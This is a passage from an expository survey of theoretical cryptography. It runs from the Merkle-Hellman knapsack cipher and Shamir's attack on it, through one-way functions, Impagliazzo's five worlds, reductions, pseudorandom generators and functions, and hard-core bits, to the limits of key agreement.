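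Shimon Even and Yacov Yacobi found a less contrived example in 1979. They designed a cipher based on the knapsack problem and showed that breaking it is NP-hard. Abraham Lempel then showed that the cipher is almost always easy to break because it is close to linear. Even and Yacobi knew of no other natural problem that was NP-hard and almost always easy.

### The Merkle-Hellman knapsack

Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published the best-known knapsack cipher in 1978. The receiver publishes a list of whole numbers, called weights. The sender writes the message in bits, adds up the weights that line up with the 1s, and sends the total. An eavesdropper must solve a knapsack problem to recover the message from the total. The receiver would face the same problem, so she needs a private shortcut.

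The receiver starts with an easy list, where each weight is larger than the sum of all the earlier ones, such as 2, 3, 7, 14. She then disguises it by multiplying each weight by a secret number, here 10, and keeping the remainder after division by a secret modulus, here 31. This gives the public weights 20, 30, 8, 16. The message 1011 becomes 20 + 8 + 16 = 44. Multiplying by 28 undoes multiplying by 10 modulo 31, so the receiver computes 44 × 28 modulo 31 and gets 23. She works down from the largest weight and finds that 23 = 14 + 7 + 2, so the message was 1011. In the full system she also shuffles the public list.

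Odlyzko's *The Rise and Fall of Knapsack Cryptosystems* explains why the Merkle-Hellman cipher was appealing. With about 100 weights of 200 bits each, it could run more than 100 times faster than RSA, and the best known algorithm for general knapsacks would need about 2⁵⁰ operations. Experts were suspicious of it anyway. Shamir and Zippel's *On the Security of the Merkle-Hellman Cryptographic Scheme* (1978) broke a simplified version, though the full system seemed to resist their attack. Shamir's *On the Cryptocomplexity of Knapsack Systems* argued that analysing such ciphers needed a complexity theory that was "less worst-case oriented". *The Cryptographic Security of Compact Knapsacks (Preliminary Report)* (1980) offered some reassurance, arguing that, under certain assumptions, finding the hidden shortcut is as hard as solving general knapsack problems.

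In the spring of 1982 Adi Shamir announced a polynomial-time attack on the basic system. Write U for the number that undoes the disguise and M for the modulus, so U = 28 and M = 31 in the example. Multiplying a public weight a by U gives a small secret weight b plus some whole number k of copies of M. So aU = kM + b, and dividing by aM gives

U/M − k/a = b/(aM).

The right-hand side is tiny, so the fraction k/a is very close to U/M for every weight on the list. In the example the four fractions are 18/20, 27/30, 7/8 and 14/16, and U/M is about 0.903. In the real system, the fractions for the five smallest secret weights agree to about 90 decimal places. The attacker doesn't know the numerators, but such close agreement is so rare that usually only one set of numerators produces it. Shamir noticed that a theorem of Hendrik Lenstra could be used to find them in polynomial time. The attacker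 also doesn't know which public weights come from the five smallest secret ones, but there are only about n⁵ choices to try.

The attacker can use any pair with nearly the same ratio as the receiver's U and M, provided it turns the public weights back into an easy list. In the example, 37 and 41 have a ratio of about 0.902.

| Receiver's secret weight | Public weight | Attacker's weight (public weight × 37 modulo 41) |
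|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 2 |
| 3 | 30 | 3 |
| 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 14 | 16 | 18 |

The attacker multiplies the ciphertext 44 by 37 modulo 41 and gets 29, which is 18 + 9 + 2, so the message is 1011. She can read messages about as fast as the receiver can.

Lagarias showed that one version of the attack breaks all but a fraction c/n of the keys, where c is a constant that depends on how much longer the ciphertext is than the message. The proportion of keys that resist it therefore shrinks as the keys get longer. Ernest Brickell soon broke a version that disguised the weights several times. Other attacks ignored the disguise and solved most knapsacks whose weights are large compared with their number. The 1980 argument had compared finding the shortcut with solving general knapsacks. Since the shortcut turned out to be easy to find, either the argument's assumptions were wrong or general knapsacks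 are easy too.

Breaking such a cipher is also probably not NP-hard, even in the worst case. Odlyzko cites a theorem of Gilles Brassard that a cipher can be NP-hard to break only if NP = co-NP. Few complexity theorists expect this, since it would mean that every "no" answer to a problem in NP has a short proof, as every "yes" answer does. The idea is that a ciphertext has only one plaintext, so a question such as "does the message begin with 1?" has a short proof either way. The proof is the message itself, which the checker can encrypt and compare with the ciphertext.

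Even, Selman and Yacobi (1984), in *The Complexity of Promise Problems with Applications to Public-Key Cryptography*, showed that this reasoning is not conclusive. An attacker's algorithm has to work only on valid keys and ciphertexts, and it may output anything on other inputs. A question restricted in this way can have short proofs for both answers and still be NP-hard. For example, suppose exactly one of two formulas is satisfiable, and the question is which. A solution to that formula proves the answer. But anyone who could always answer the question could also solve satisfiability. She would set a formula's first variable to true and then to false, ask which of the two resulting formulas is satisfiable, keep that one, and repeat until every variable had a value. So a public-key cipher that is NP-hard to break may exist, but NP-hardness alone would not make it safe for typical keys.

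### One-way functions

Cryptographers needed a notion of hardness that refers to random inputs from the start. A function f from bit strings to bit strings is one-way if a polynomial-time algorithm computes it and if, for every probabilistic polynomial-time adversary A, there is a negligible function μ such that

Pr[A(1ⁿ, f(x)) outputs some z with f(z) = f(x)] ≤ μ(n),

where x is a random n-bit string and the probability also covers A's own coin flips. The adversary wins by finding any input that gives the same output, whether or not it is x. Otherwise a function that sends every string to 0 would count as one-way, since nobody can recover x from 0. The notation 1ⁿ stands for a string of n ones, which gives the adversary time polynomial in n even if f(x) is very short. Without it, a function that outputs only the length of x would count as one-way, because the adversary would not have time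 to write down an n-bit answer.

Multiplication, the usual example of a one-way function because factoring seems hard, does not quite meet the definition. The product of two random whole numbers has a 75% chance of being even, and an adversary can then answer correctly with 2 and half the product. Factoring seems to be hard when both numbers are primes of similar length. About one in 710 random 1,024-bit numbers is prime, so about one pair in 500,000 consists of two primes. Goldwasser calls a function like this a weak one-way function, because every efficient adversary fails on at least a non-negligible fraction of the inputs.

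Andrew Yao showed in 1982 how to turn any weak one-way function into a strong one. The new function applies the weak one to many independent inputs and outputs all the results, and an adversary must invert every one. If the weak function multiplies two numbers, then among ten million random pairs of 1,024-bit numbers, the chance that no pair consists of two primes is about two in a billion.

This calculation is not a proof, because an adversary might attack all the results together. Suppose an adversary inverts the whole list of m results with probability ε. To invert a single f(x), we can place it at a random position in a list, fill the other positions with results computed from random inputs, run the adversary, and repeat many times. This works for any x on which the adversary succeeds with probability at least ε/2m in some position. Call the other inputs bad. The probability that a list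 contains a bad input and the adversary still inverts it is at most m × ε/2m = ε/2, so the remaining ε/2 must come from lists with no bad input. If bad inputs made up a fraction β of all inputs, such lists would occur with probability (1 − β)ᵐ, which is smaller than ε/2 for large enough m. So bad inputs must be rarer than the weak one-way function allows, which is a contradiction.

In the example, the input to the new function is about 2.5 gigabytes. Designers who rely on factoring avoid inputs this large by choosing primes from the start. The theorem matters mainly because it shows that weak one-way functions exist if and only if strong ones do.

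### Why P ≠ NP may not be enough

If one-way functions exist, then P ≠ NP. To see why, suppose P = NP and take any function f that is easy to compute. Given an output y, ask whether some n-bit x that begins with 0 satisfies f(x) = y. This question is in NP, because anyone can check a proposed x by computing f(x), so by assumption a fast algorithm answers it. If the answer is yes, fix the first bit as 0, and otherwise fix it as 1. Then do the same for each remaining bit, keeping the bits already fixed. After n questions, all of x is known. This works for every y that f can produce, so f is not one-way.

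Nobody knows whether P ≠ NP implies that one-way functions exist. One obstacle is that problems in NP might be hard only on rare inputs. Goldreich writes that proving that worst-case hardness implies average-case hardness would be a breakthrough in complexity theory. The other obstacle is that random inputs might be hard for everyone, including the person who picked them. A cipher's legitimate users need hard problems they already know the answers to, and a one-way function lets them create one by picking x and computing f(x).

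In *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (1995), Impagliazzo sorted the possibilities into five worlds, any of which might be ours. He illustrated them with a story about Professor Grouse, the teacher who asked the young Gauss to add up the numbers from 1 to 100 and now wants revenge. Grouse must stump Gauss with a problem in front of the class and then show the class the answer.

| World | What holds there | How Grouse fares | What cryptography is possible |
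|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or nearly | Gauss solves everything | Almost none |
| Heuristica | NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average | Finding a hard problem takes Grouse about as long as solving it takes Gauss | Almost none |
| Pessiland | NP problems are hard on average, but there are no one-way functions | Grouse stumps Gauss but cannot solve the problem either | Almost none |
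| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption does not | Grouse stumps Gauss and shows the answer | Shared-key ciphers, digital signatures, zero-knowledge proofs |
| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption exists | Grouse and a favourite pupil agree on a problem in open class that only Gauss cannot solve | Nearly everything |

Hard problems almost never come up in Heuristica, but Impagliazzo points out that they could build up over time, making it less convenient than Algorithmica. Suppose solving a problem takes twice as long as thinking it up, and each solution suggests the next problem. If the first problem takes a day to think up and two days to solve, the second has taken three days to think up and takes six to solve, and the third has taken nine days to think up. The eleventh has taken 59,049 days to think up and takes twice that to solve.

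Impagliazzo calls Pessiland the worst of his five possible worlds because its hard problems are an obstacle to everyone but can't be used for security. If there were a method for generating hard problems together with their solutions, the function that turns the method's random coin flips into a problem would be one-way. Since Pessiland has no one-way functions, an adversary could find coin flips that produce the same problem and use them to work out a solution.

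Impagliazzo used oracles to decide whether a world was possible. An oracle is an imaginary subroutine that answers some type of question in one step. Many proof techniques in complexity theory still work when every algorithm can consult the same oracle, so they cannot rule out a world that holds with some oracle. By 1995 researchers had found such oracles for Algorithmica, Minicrypt and Cryptomania, and for one version of Heuristica.

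Impagliazzo thought Cryptomania was the closest to the real world because RSA appeared to be secure, but he called the existence of public-key cryptography "fragile at best". At the time, all the public-key systems thought to be secure relied on the difficulty of factoring or of a closely related problem, the discrete logarithm. Peter Shor had just shown that a quantum computer could solve both. Liu and Pass also list lattice problems as a candidate for one-way functions. These problems concern regular grids of points in many dimensions, and Shor's algorithm is not known to solve them.

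### Does cryptography need one-way functions?

In 1989 Impagliazzo and Michael Luby proved that many cryptographic tasks are impossible without one-way functions. This is easiest to see for public-key encryption. The receiver flips coins and computes a public key and a private key from them. An adversary who could invert the function that turns coins into a public key could find coins that give the same public key and compute a working private key from them.

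For a shared-key cipher, the argument uses the same counting as Shannon's bound on key length. Suppose keys have 128 bits and messages have 256. Consider the function that takes a key, a message and the sender's coin flips, and outputs the ciphertext together with the message. If there are no one-way functions, Yao's result means there are no weak ones either, so some efficient algorithm inverts this function almost every time, at least for infinitely many key lengths. An adversary can use this inverter to win the security game. She picks two random messages, m₀ and m₁, receives a ciphertext, and runs the inverter on the ciphertext paired with m₀. If the challenger encrypted m₀, the inverter almost always finds a key that encrypts m₀ to that ciphertext. If the challenger encrypted m₁, almost certainly no such key exists, because 2¹²⁸ keys can decrypt a ciphertext to at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶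 possible messages. The argument fails when keys are as long as messages, as in the one-time pad.

Computational indistinguishability, the property behind the definitions of the 1980s, also depends on one-way functions. Goldwasser cites a theorem that one-way functions exist if and only if there are two efficient ways of generating strings that an observer with unlimited time could tell apart but an efficient observer could not. Without one-way functions, the definition would do no more than a purely statistical comparison.

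Impagliazzo and Luby's result covers parties who exchange ordinary bits. If they can exchange quantum states, some cryptography may survive without one-way functions. An adversary cannot in general copy an unknown quantum state or read it without disturbing it, so an algorithm that inverts functions on bit strings may not help her. In 2021 William Kretschmer studied pseudorandom states, which an efficient observer cannot tell from random quantum states, even with many copies. He constructed an oracle with which these states exist although quantum computers can solve every problem in QMA, the quantum counterpart of NP, so no one-way function withstands a quantum computer with that oracle.

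In *Quantum commitments and signatures without one-way functions* (2021), Morimae and Yamakawa used such states to build commitments, which work like the locked boxes in the three-colouring protocol, and digital signatures that are safe to use once. Prabhanjan Ananth, Luowen Qian and Henry Yuen independently built commitments and a form of encryption. Without quantum states, commitments exist if and only if one-way functions do. Dakshita Khurana and Kabir Tomer later built quantum commitments from a quantum version of a one-way function, in which a key is easy to turn into a quantum state but hard to recover from it. *Commitments are equivalent to statistically-verifiable one-way state generators* (2024) showed that a variant of this object exists if and only if quantum commitments do.

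These constructions still rest on unproved assumptions. Kretschmer's oracle shows only that standard techniques cannot derive one-way functions from pseudorandom states, and nobody has shown that pseudorandom states actually exist without one-way functions. But the results mean that one-way functions are the minimum assumption only for a particular kind of communication.

Quantum communication also weakens the distinction between Minicrypt and Cryptomania. In oblivious transfer, a sender has two messages and the receiver gets one of them, without the sender learning which. Morimae and Yamakawa note that quantum states and one-way functions are enough to do this. With ordinary communication, one-way functions are not known to be enough, and Impagliazzo and Steven Rudich found strong evidence that they are not.

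### A single problem equivalent to one-way functions

Factoring might turn out to be easy even if one-way functions exist, in which case cryptographers would need another candidate. Leonid Levin constructed a function that is one-way if any function is, but it works by running through all possible programs, and Liu and Pass call it artificial. They found a natural problem that is hard on random inputs exactly when one-way functions exist, and Soviet mathematicians had been studying it since the 1960s.

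The time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written Kᵗ(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t(n) steps, where n is the length of x. A string of a million zeros has a very short program, but a string of a million coin flips almost certainly has none much shorter than the string itself, because there are far fewer short programs than million-bit strings. Fewer than one in 1,024 of the 1,000-bit strings has a program shorter than 990 bits, so an algorithm that always answers "1,000" is within about ten bits of the right answer for 99.9 percent of them.

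Finding the exact value of Kᵗ seems harder. Liu and Pass call Kᵗ mildly hard on average if, for some polynomial p, every probabilistic polynomial-time algorithm fails to compute it correctly on at least a fraction 1/p(n) of the n-bit strings, for all large enough n. They proved that, for every polynomial t(n) ≥ (1 + ε)n with constant ε > 0, one-way functions exist if and only if Kᵗ is mildly hard on average.

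The one-way function built from the hardness of Kᵗ takes a number ℓ and a string of bits, runs the first ℓ bits as a program for t(n) steps, and outputs ℓ together with whatever the program printed. An adversary who could invert this function could take a string z and look for an input that produces (1, z), then (2, z), and so on. The first ℓ for which she succeeds is the length of the shortest program that prints z within t(n) steps.

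The function's outputs are not uniformly random strings, so the adversary might do well on them and still fail on typical z. Liu and Pass rule this out by counting. Every n-bit string has a program of at most n + c bits, for some constant c, because a program can contain the string. A random choice of ℓ and program bits therefore produces z, along with its shortest length, with probability at least about 1/n times the 2⁻ⁿ it has under uniform choice. The adversary's error rate on uniform strings is then at most about n times its error rate on the function's outputs, so an adversary who inverts the function on nearly all inputs computes Kᵗ for nearly all strings. This makes the function weakly one-way, and Yao's method turns it into a one-way function.

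For the converse, Liu and Pass start from the fact that one-way functions give pseudorandom generators. If a generator stretches 128 bits to 256, every output has a short program, consisting of the seed and the generator's code. An algorithm that computed Kᵗ correctly on every string would return a value near 128 for the generator's output and near 256 for a random string, and so could tell them apart. But an algorithm that makes occasional mistakes might make them on the generator's outputs, which are a tiny fraction of all 256-bit strings. They therefore built a generator that stretches its seed by only a few bits, a number proportional to log n, and loses almost none of the seed's randomness. Enough of its outputs are then spread widely among all strings that an algorithm that rarely errs must get many of them right.

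The theorem replaces a question about all possible functions with a question about one problem, though it does not prove that one-way functions exist. It also makes the gap between worst-case and average-case hardness easier to study. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2018 that if Kᵗ is hard to approximate in the worst case, then it is hard on average for algorithms that may say "don't know" but never give a wrong answer. The theorem by Liu and Pass requires hardness against algorithms that are sometimes wrong. This difference matters in the random satisfiability problem, where always answering "no" is nearly always right, but nobody knows an efficient algorithm that is never wrong and seldom says "don't know". If someone extended Hirahara's result to algorithms that make mistakes, the existence of one-way functions would follow from a worst-case assumption.

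Their sequel, *On one-way functions from NP-complete problems* (2021), proved a similar equivalence for an NP-complete variant, in which the program receives a second string as input. Worst-case and average-case hardness now apply to the same problem, though nobody has derived average-case hardness from worst-case hardness. According to *Optimal Coding for Randomized Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications* (2024), Ilango, Ren and Santhanam showed that one-way functions exist if and only if ordinary Kolmogorov complexity, with no time limit, is hard on average for some distribution of strings that an efficient algorithm can generate. A researcher constructing a one-way function can therefore choose the distribution, which seems easier than proving hardness for uniformly random strings. The paper presents this line of work as a possible way to rule out Pessiland, which was still an open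 problem as of 2024.

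## What does a proof by reduction establish?

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, so cryptographers instead prove that if some problem is hard, then a given scheme is secure. They do this by reduction, a method they adapted from the theory of NP-completeness.

In complexity theory, a reduction translates one problem into another. For example, a satisfiability problem becomes a network that has a valid three-colouring exactly when some setting of the variables meets all the conditions. In cryptography, a reduction turns any algorithm that breaks a scheme into one that solves a problem assumed hard. So if that problem is hard, nobody can break the scheme.

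A cryptographic reduction follows the same logic, but it can assume much less about the algorithm it uses. An algorithm for three-colouring must be right about every network, so the translation can produce networks that would almost never come up at random. An adversary might succeed only against typical keys, and even then only occasionally. The reduction therefore has to give it inputs that look like those in a real attack, and extract a solution from answers that are often wrong. In his proof about weak one-way functions, Yao did both by hiding the value to invert among random ones and running the adversary many times.

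In *A Pseudorandom Generator from Any One-Way Function*, Håstad, Impagliazzo and colleagues (1999) define a reduction as a pair of procedures. The first uses an existing scheme, f, as a subroutine to build a new scheme. The second uses any adversary that breaks the new scheme as a subroutine to break f. They rate an adversary by its running time divided by its probability of success, so one that takes 2⁴⁰ steps and succeeds with probability 2⁻²⁰ has a rating of 2⁶⁰. In a good reduction, the attack on f has a rating only slightly higher than that of the adversary it uses. Reductions also compose. If breaking B gives a way to break A, and breaking C gives a way to break B, then breaking C gives a way to break A, so cryptographers can build complicated schemes in stages.

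### Pseudorandom generators

The pseudorandom generators described earlier are deterministic polynomial-time algorithms. If G turns an n-bit seed into ℓ(n) bits, then for every probabilistic polynomial-time algorithm D the difference

|Pr[D(G(s)) = 1] − Pr[D(w) = 1]|

is negligible, where s is a random seed and w is a random string of ℓ(n) bits.

Programmers had long judged random-number generators by a much weaker standard, a fixed list of statistical tests. A linear congruential generator, for example, multiplies the last number by a constant, adds another constant and keeps the remainder after dividing by a modulus. Suppose the modulus is 31 and the generator produces 5, 20, 3. The differences between successive numbers are 15 and 14 (modulo 31), and 15 × 3 leaves remainder 14, so the multiplier is 3. The added constant is 5, because 3 × 5 + 5 = 20, so the next number is 3 × 3 + 5 = 14.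 Håstad and colleagues note that such generators pass many standard tests but fail at least one polynomial-time test.

Manuel Blum and Silvio Micali gave the first cryptographic definition of a pseudorandom generator in 1982. They required that no efficient algorithm can predict the next bit of output from the earlier bits noticeably better than by guessing. According to Levin's *One Way Functions and Pseudorandom Generators*, they built such a generator on the assumption that raising a number to a power modulo another is one-way. Yao gave the definition above in the same year and showed that the two are equivalent.

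To see why unpredictable bits are enough, suppose some test outputs 1 on 60 percent of a generator's 1,000-bit strings and on 50 percent of random ones. Consider strings whose first i bits come from the generator and whose other bits are random. As i goes from 0 to 1,000, the test's rate of 1s rises from 50 to 60 percent, an average of 0.01 percentage points per step. A predictor can pick i at random, take the first i bits of a real output, fill in the rest with random bits and run the test. If the test outputs 1, the predictor guesses that the generator's next bit is the random bit it put in position i + 1, and otherwise it guesses the opposite. It is right 50.01 percent of the time. In general, for outputs of ℓ(n) bits, the predictor has at least 1/ℓ(n) of the test's advantage, so if the test's advantage is not negligible, neither is the predictor's.

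### Masking a message

Two people who share a random seed s can encrypt a message m as G(s) ⊕ m, where ⊕ is XOR. The security game is the same as before, except that there is no public key. Suppose an adversary A wins it with probability ½ + e. The following algorithm D uses A to test whether a string w came from the generator.

1. D runs A, which picks two messages m₀ and m₁ of the same length as w.
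2. D flips a fair coin and gives A either w ⊕ m₀ or w ⊕ m₁.
3. A guesses which message it was.
4. D outputs 1 if A is right and 0 if A is wrong.

If w came from the generator, A is seeing exactly what it would see in a real attack, so it is right with probability ½ + e. If w is random, D has used a one-time pad. Every ciphertext is then equally likely for either message, so A's guess cannot depend on the coin, and it is right with probability exactly ½. The difference is

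Pr[D(G(s)) = 1] − Pr[D(w) = 1] = (½ + e) − ½ = e.

D takes only a few more steps than A. If G is a pseudorandom generator, D's advantage is negligible, so e is too. The proof doesn't depend on how A works, because D only gives it inputs and reads its answers.

### From one message to a billion

A real sender encrypts many messages, and an adversary that learns almost nothing from one ciphertext might learn more from a billion. Suppose the sender masks q messages, each with a fresh seed. The adversary now picks two lists of q messages, the challenger encrypts one of them, and the adversary guesses which.

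The proof uses the hybrid argument again, but changes one message at a time, whereas Goldwasser and Micali changed one bit at a time. Let hybrid i be a list of ciphertexts in which the first i encrypt messages from the second list and the rest encrypt messages from the first. Hybrid 0 is then an encryption of the first list, and hybrid q is an encryption of the second. Let pᵢ be the probability that the adversary answers "second" when given hybrid i. Its advantage in the game is (p_q − p₀)/2.

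To attack a single message, we pick a position i from 1 to q at random, put the challenger's ciphertext there, encrypt the other messages ourselves and give the adversary's answer as our own. The adversary sees hybrid i − 1 or hybrid i, depending on which message the challenger chose, so our advantage for each i is (pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁)/2. Averaging over all positions cancels the intermediate terms and leaves (p_q − p₀)/(2q), which is the adversary's advantage divided by q.

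The adversary may never have received a mixed list, since the game uses only hybrids 0 and q. Goldreich points out that this doesn't matter. An algorithm produces some output on any input, and the proof needs only that the probabilities start at p₀ and end at p_q.

So if no efficient adversary has an advantage above 2⁻⁸⁰ on one message, none has an advantage above q × 2⁻⁸⁰ on q messages. For 2³⁰ messages (about a billion), the bound is 2⁻⁵⁰, or roughly one in 10¹⁵. If the bound for one message were 2⁻⁴⁰, the bound for a billion would be 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in a thousand, which is too high to be reassuring. These are upper bounds, and the best real attack might have a much smaller advantage.

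These numbers do not appear in the asymptotic theorem, because a negligible function times a polynomial is still negligible. The new attack must also run in polynomial time, which it does because it consists of the old attack plus at most q(n) encryptions. Both steps rely on sums and products of polynomials being polynomials. If the argument needed 2ⁿ hybrids, it would prove nothing. Because polynomial factors do not affect the theorem, it makes no distinction between a loss of 2³⁰ and no loss at all, which has led to disputes about what such proofs are worth in practice.

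### What the proof leaves conditional

The masking theorem shows that any attack on the cipher gives an equally good test against the generator, but it does not show that no such test exists. The generator's security usually rests on another reduction, and the chain of reductions ends at an assumption, such as that factoring is hard. Goldreich writes that the only justification he can offer for assuming that one-way functions exist is the combined belief of hundreds or thousands of researchers.

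Goldwasser calls reductions a double-edged sword. Suppose someone proves that a cipher is secure if and only if factoring has no polynomial-time algorithm. Then either users have a secure cipher, or breaking it gives mathematicians a fast way to factor.

Goldreich argues against simply assuming that a cipher is secure, because a definition of security might be impossible to satisfy, and the way to find out is to build something that satisfies it from a simpler and better-understood assumption. Before he, Micali and Wigderson constructed zero-knowledge proofs for every problem in NP, researchers had believed that no such proofs existed. If they had started from assumptions about which zero-knowledge proofs exist, they would probably have assumed the wrong thing.

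A reduction also works in only one direction. If someone solves the hard problem, the scheme may still be secure, unless a second proof shows that a solution gives an attack. The masking cipher has such a proof. An adversary who can recognise the generator's output can choose a string of zeros as one message and a random string as the other. The ciphertext is then either the generator's output or a random string, and she can tell which.

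The theorem also covers only an adversary who eavesdrops. An attacker who can alter the ciphertext can flip a bit of the message, as in Goldwasser and Micali's scheme.

### The Goldreich-Levin bit

Cryptographers in the 1980s built much of their work by chaining reductions together, starting from a one-way function. A one-way function f may still expose part of its input x, as exponentiation modulo p does, but a pseudorandom generator needs at least one bit that stays hidden. This is called a hard-core bit of f. It is easy to compute from x, but no efficient algorithm can guess it from f(x) with more than a negligible advantage over chance.

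Yao had shown in 1982 how to get such a bit from a one-way permutation, a one-way function that rearranges the set of n-bit strings. His construction cuts the input into k³ pieces of k bits each and applies the function to each piece. Goldreich and Levin (1989), in *A Hard-Core Predicate for all One-Way Functions*, objected that at practical sizes the pieces are so small that an attacker can invert the function on each one by trying every possible value. An input of about a million bits, for example, gives pieces of only 32 bits.

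Goldreich and Levin's hard-core bit works for every one-way function f. It is the parity of a random selection of the bits of x, marked by a random string r. The parity is 1 if an odd number of the marked bits are 1s, and 0 otherwise. If x is 1011 and r is 0110, the marked bits are 0 and 1, so the parity is 1. Goldreich and Levin proved that no efficient algorithm given f(x) and r can guess this parity noticeably better than a coin toss.

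The proof turns a predictor of parities into an algorithm that finds x. Flipping the first bit of r adds the first bit of x to the selection, or removes it. In the example, r becomes 1110, the marked bits are 1, 0 and 1, and the parity is 0. Since the parity changed, the first bit of x is 1. If the predictor is right for 90 percent of the choices of r, its answers for r and for the flipped r are both right at least 80 percent of the time, and a majority vote over many random choices of r gives the first bit of x. The same method finds the other bits.

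Asking the predictor for both parities of each pair fails if it is right only 51 percent of the time. Each answer can be wrong 49 percent of the time, so both are guaranteed to be right only 2 percent of the time. Goldreich and Levin's result requires a way to ask the predictor for one parity of each pair and get the other without it.

In Goldreich's version of the proof, we pick, say, twenty random strings and guess the parity of x for each. There are 2²⁰ possible sets of guesses, so we can try them all, and one must be right. We combine the strings by XOR in every possible way, which gives about a million new strings. The parity for a combination is the XOR of the parities for its parts, so the twenty guesses determine all of them. For each combination, we ask the predictor only for the parity with one bit flipped, and XOR its answer with the parity we already have to get a vote on that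 bit of x. When the guesses are right, about 51 percent of the votes are right.

The million strings are not fully independent, because they all come from the same twenty. But any two of them are independent of each other, which limits how far the vote is likely to stray from its average. With these numbers, a majority vote gets any particular bit of x wrong with probability at most about one in 400. If x has 128 bits, all of them come out right more than two-thirds of the time. We can recognise the right answer by computing f on each candidate and comparing the result with f(x).

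The predictor may do better on some values of x than on others. If it is right 52 percent of the time overall, it must be right at least 51 percent of the time for at least 2 percent of the values of x. Inverting the function on those values is enough, since a one-way function must resist inversion on all but a negligible fraction of inputs.

### Generators from any one-way function

A one-way permutation f now gives a generator that takes two random n-bit strings, x and r, and outputs f(x), r and the Goldreich-Levin bit. Because f only rearranges the strings, f(x) is as random as x. The last bit looks random to any efficient observer. With n = 128, the generator turns 256 bits into 257.

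One extra bit is enough, because we can run the generator again on its own output. Each round, we set aside one of the 257 bits and use the other 256 as the next seed, so a million rounds give a million bits. Another hybrid argument, with one hybrid for each round, shows that the result is pseudorandom and that security falls by at most a factor of a million.

If f is not a permutation, this can fail in two ways. The output may not look random, since a one-way function is still one-way if you add a hundred zeros to every output. Several inputs may also share an output, so f(x) contains less randomness than x, and one hidden bit may not make up the difference.

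Håstad and colleagues solved both problems by running f on many independent inputs and passing the results through hash functions, which turn long strings of uneven randomness into shorter strings that are nearly uniform. One hash recovers the randomness of the inputs that f destroyed. Another extracts the randomness in the outputs, and a third does the same for the hidden bits, which look more random to an efficient observer than they are. The construction gains about one bit for every 2n copies of f, but hashing wastes some bits each time, so it uses 2,000n⁶ copies to make the gain exceed the waste.

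The construction needs a very long seed. Håstad and colleagues calculated that combining their reductions gives a seed of about n³⁴ bits, that a more direct construction needs n¹⁰, and that careful analysis reduces this to n⁸. If the one-way function takes 100-bit inputs, n⁸ is 10¹⁶ bits, or more than a petabyte. An adversary who can invert f on 100 bits can break the generator, so a petabyte of secret randomness gives no more protection than 100 bits did. They called the construction unsuitable for practice, though their techniques are much more efficient for nearly all the functions that people believe to be one-way. *Efficiency Improvements in Constructing Pseudorandom Generators from One-Way Functions*, by Haitner, Reingold and Vadhan, later gave a simpler construction with better parameters.

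Although the construction is inefficient, the theorem shows that a pseudorandom generator can be built from any one-way function. The converse also holds. A generator that doubles the length of its seed is itself a one-way function, because anyone who could invert it could tell its outputs from random strings. Pseudorandom generators therefore exist if and only if one-way functions do.

### Pseudorandom functions and signatures

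The masking cipher needs a new seed for each message. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali removed this requirement with pseudorandom functions. A pseudorandom function fₛ maps n-bit inputs to n-bit outputs, and a short seed s determines all 2ⁿ of its values. An efficient observer can ask for the function's value at any inputs she chooses, but she cannot tell whether the answers come from fₛ or from a function whose values are all random.

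They built the function fₛ from a generator G that doubles the length of its seed. The seed s goes at the top of a binary tree. Applying G to it gives a string whose first half goes on the left branch and whose second half goes on the right. The same step is repeated at every branch, to a depth of n. The bits of the input give a path down the tree, left for 0 and right for 1, and fₛ outputs the string at the bottom. An input beginning 1011, for example, goes right, left, right, right. With n = 128 the tree has 2¹²⁸ endpoints, but computing each value takes only 128 applications of G.

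Replacing the strings in the tree with random ones one by one would take an exponential number of hybrids, about 2¹²⁸ when n is 128. Goldreich and his co-authors replaced a whole level at a time, which takes only n steps. An observer who asks for q values can see the effects of at most q strings on any level, so each step adds at most q times the maximum advantage against the generator. Over all n steps, the function's bound is nq times the generator's. If n is 2⁷, q is 2³⁰ and nobody can distinguish the generator's output from random with an advantage above 2⁻⁸⁰, the bound for the function is 2⁻⁴³.

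Two people who share s can now encrypt any number of messages. For each message m, the sender picks a random r and sends r together with fₛ(r) ⊕ m. The general method of proof, which Goldreich describes, first assumes that the parties share a truly random function, so each new r gives a fresh one-time pad. The only danger is that r repeats, and among 2³⁰ random 128-bit strings the chance of a repeat is about 2⁻⁶⁹. The proof then replaces the random function with fₛ. Any adversary that notices the change would distinguish fₛ from a random function.

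Digital signatures can also be built from a one-way function f. In Leslie Lamport's scheme, the signer picks random strings x₀ and x₁ and publishes f(x₀) and f(x₁). To sign the bit 0 she reveals x₀, and to sign the bit 1 she reveals x₁. Suppose a forger who has seen one bit signed can sign the other with probability ε. To invert a value y, we put y in one of the two published places, chosen at random, and f(x) in the other, for a random x that we picked. Half the time the forger asks for the signature we can give. If he then forges the other, he has inverted y, so we succeed with probability ε/2.

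Each key in Lamport's scheme signs only one bit. Moni Naor and Moti Yung built a full signature scheme from any one-way permutation in 1989, and John Rompel built one from any one-way function in 1990. Since signatures also require one-way functions, secure signature schemes exist if and only if one-way functions do.

### Why key agreement is different

Public-key encryption and key agreement are missing from this list. In key agreement, two people who share no secret settle on one over a line that an eavesdropper can hear. Impagliazzo and Rudich (1990) explained in *Limits on the Provable Consequences of One-way Permutations* why nobody had built key agreement from one-way functions.

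All the constructions above use the one-way function as a black box. They need only its outputs, so they would work with any one-way function. Impagliazzo and Rudich therefore considered a world in which everyone can query an oracle for the value of a random permutation at any input. The only way to invert the permutation is to try inputs, so it is one-way even if P = NP.

The proof starts with the case where there is no oracle. Suppose Alice and Bob hold a public conversation and end up with a shared secret. If P = NP, an eavesdropper, Eve, can efficiently pick a random computation from all those Alice might have performed, given the conversation. Alice's real computation is also a random choice from this set, so Eve gets Bob's secret exactly as often as Alice does.

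With the oracle, Alice and Bob can do slightly better. Following an idea of Ralph Merkle's, Alice picks a million random numbers below a trillion and publishes the permutation's value at each. Bob tries random numbers until one gives a value on her list, which takes him about a million attempts, and he announces that value. Both now know the number that produced it, while Eve has to try about half a trillion numbers to find it. But Eve's work is only about the square of theirs, so her attack still runs in polynomial time.

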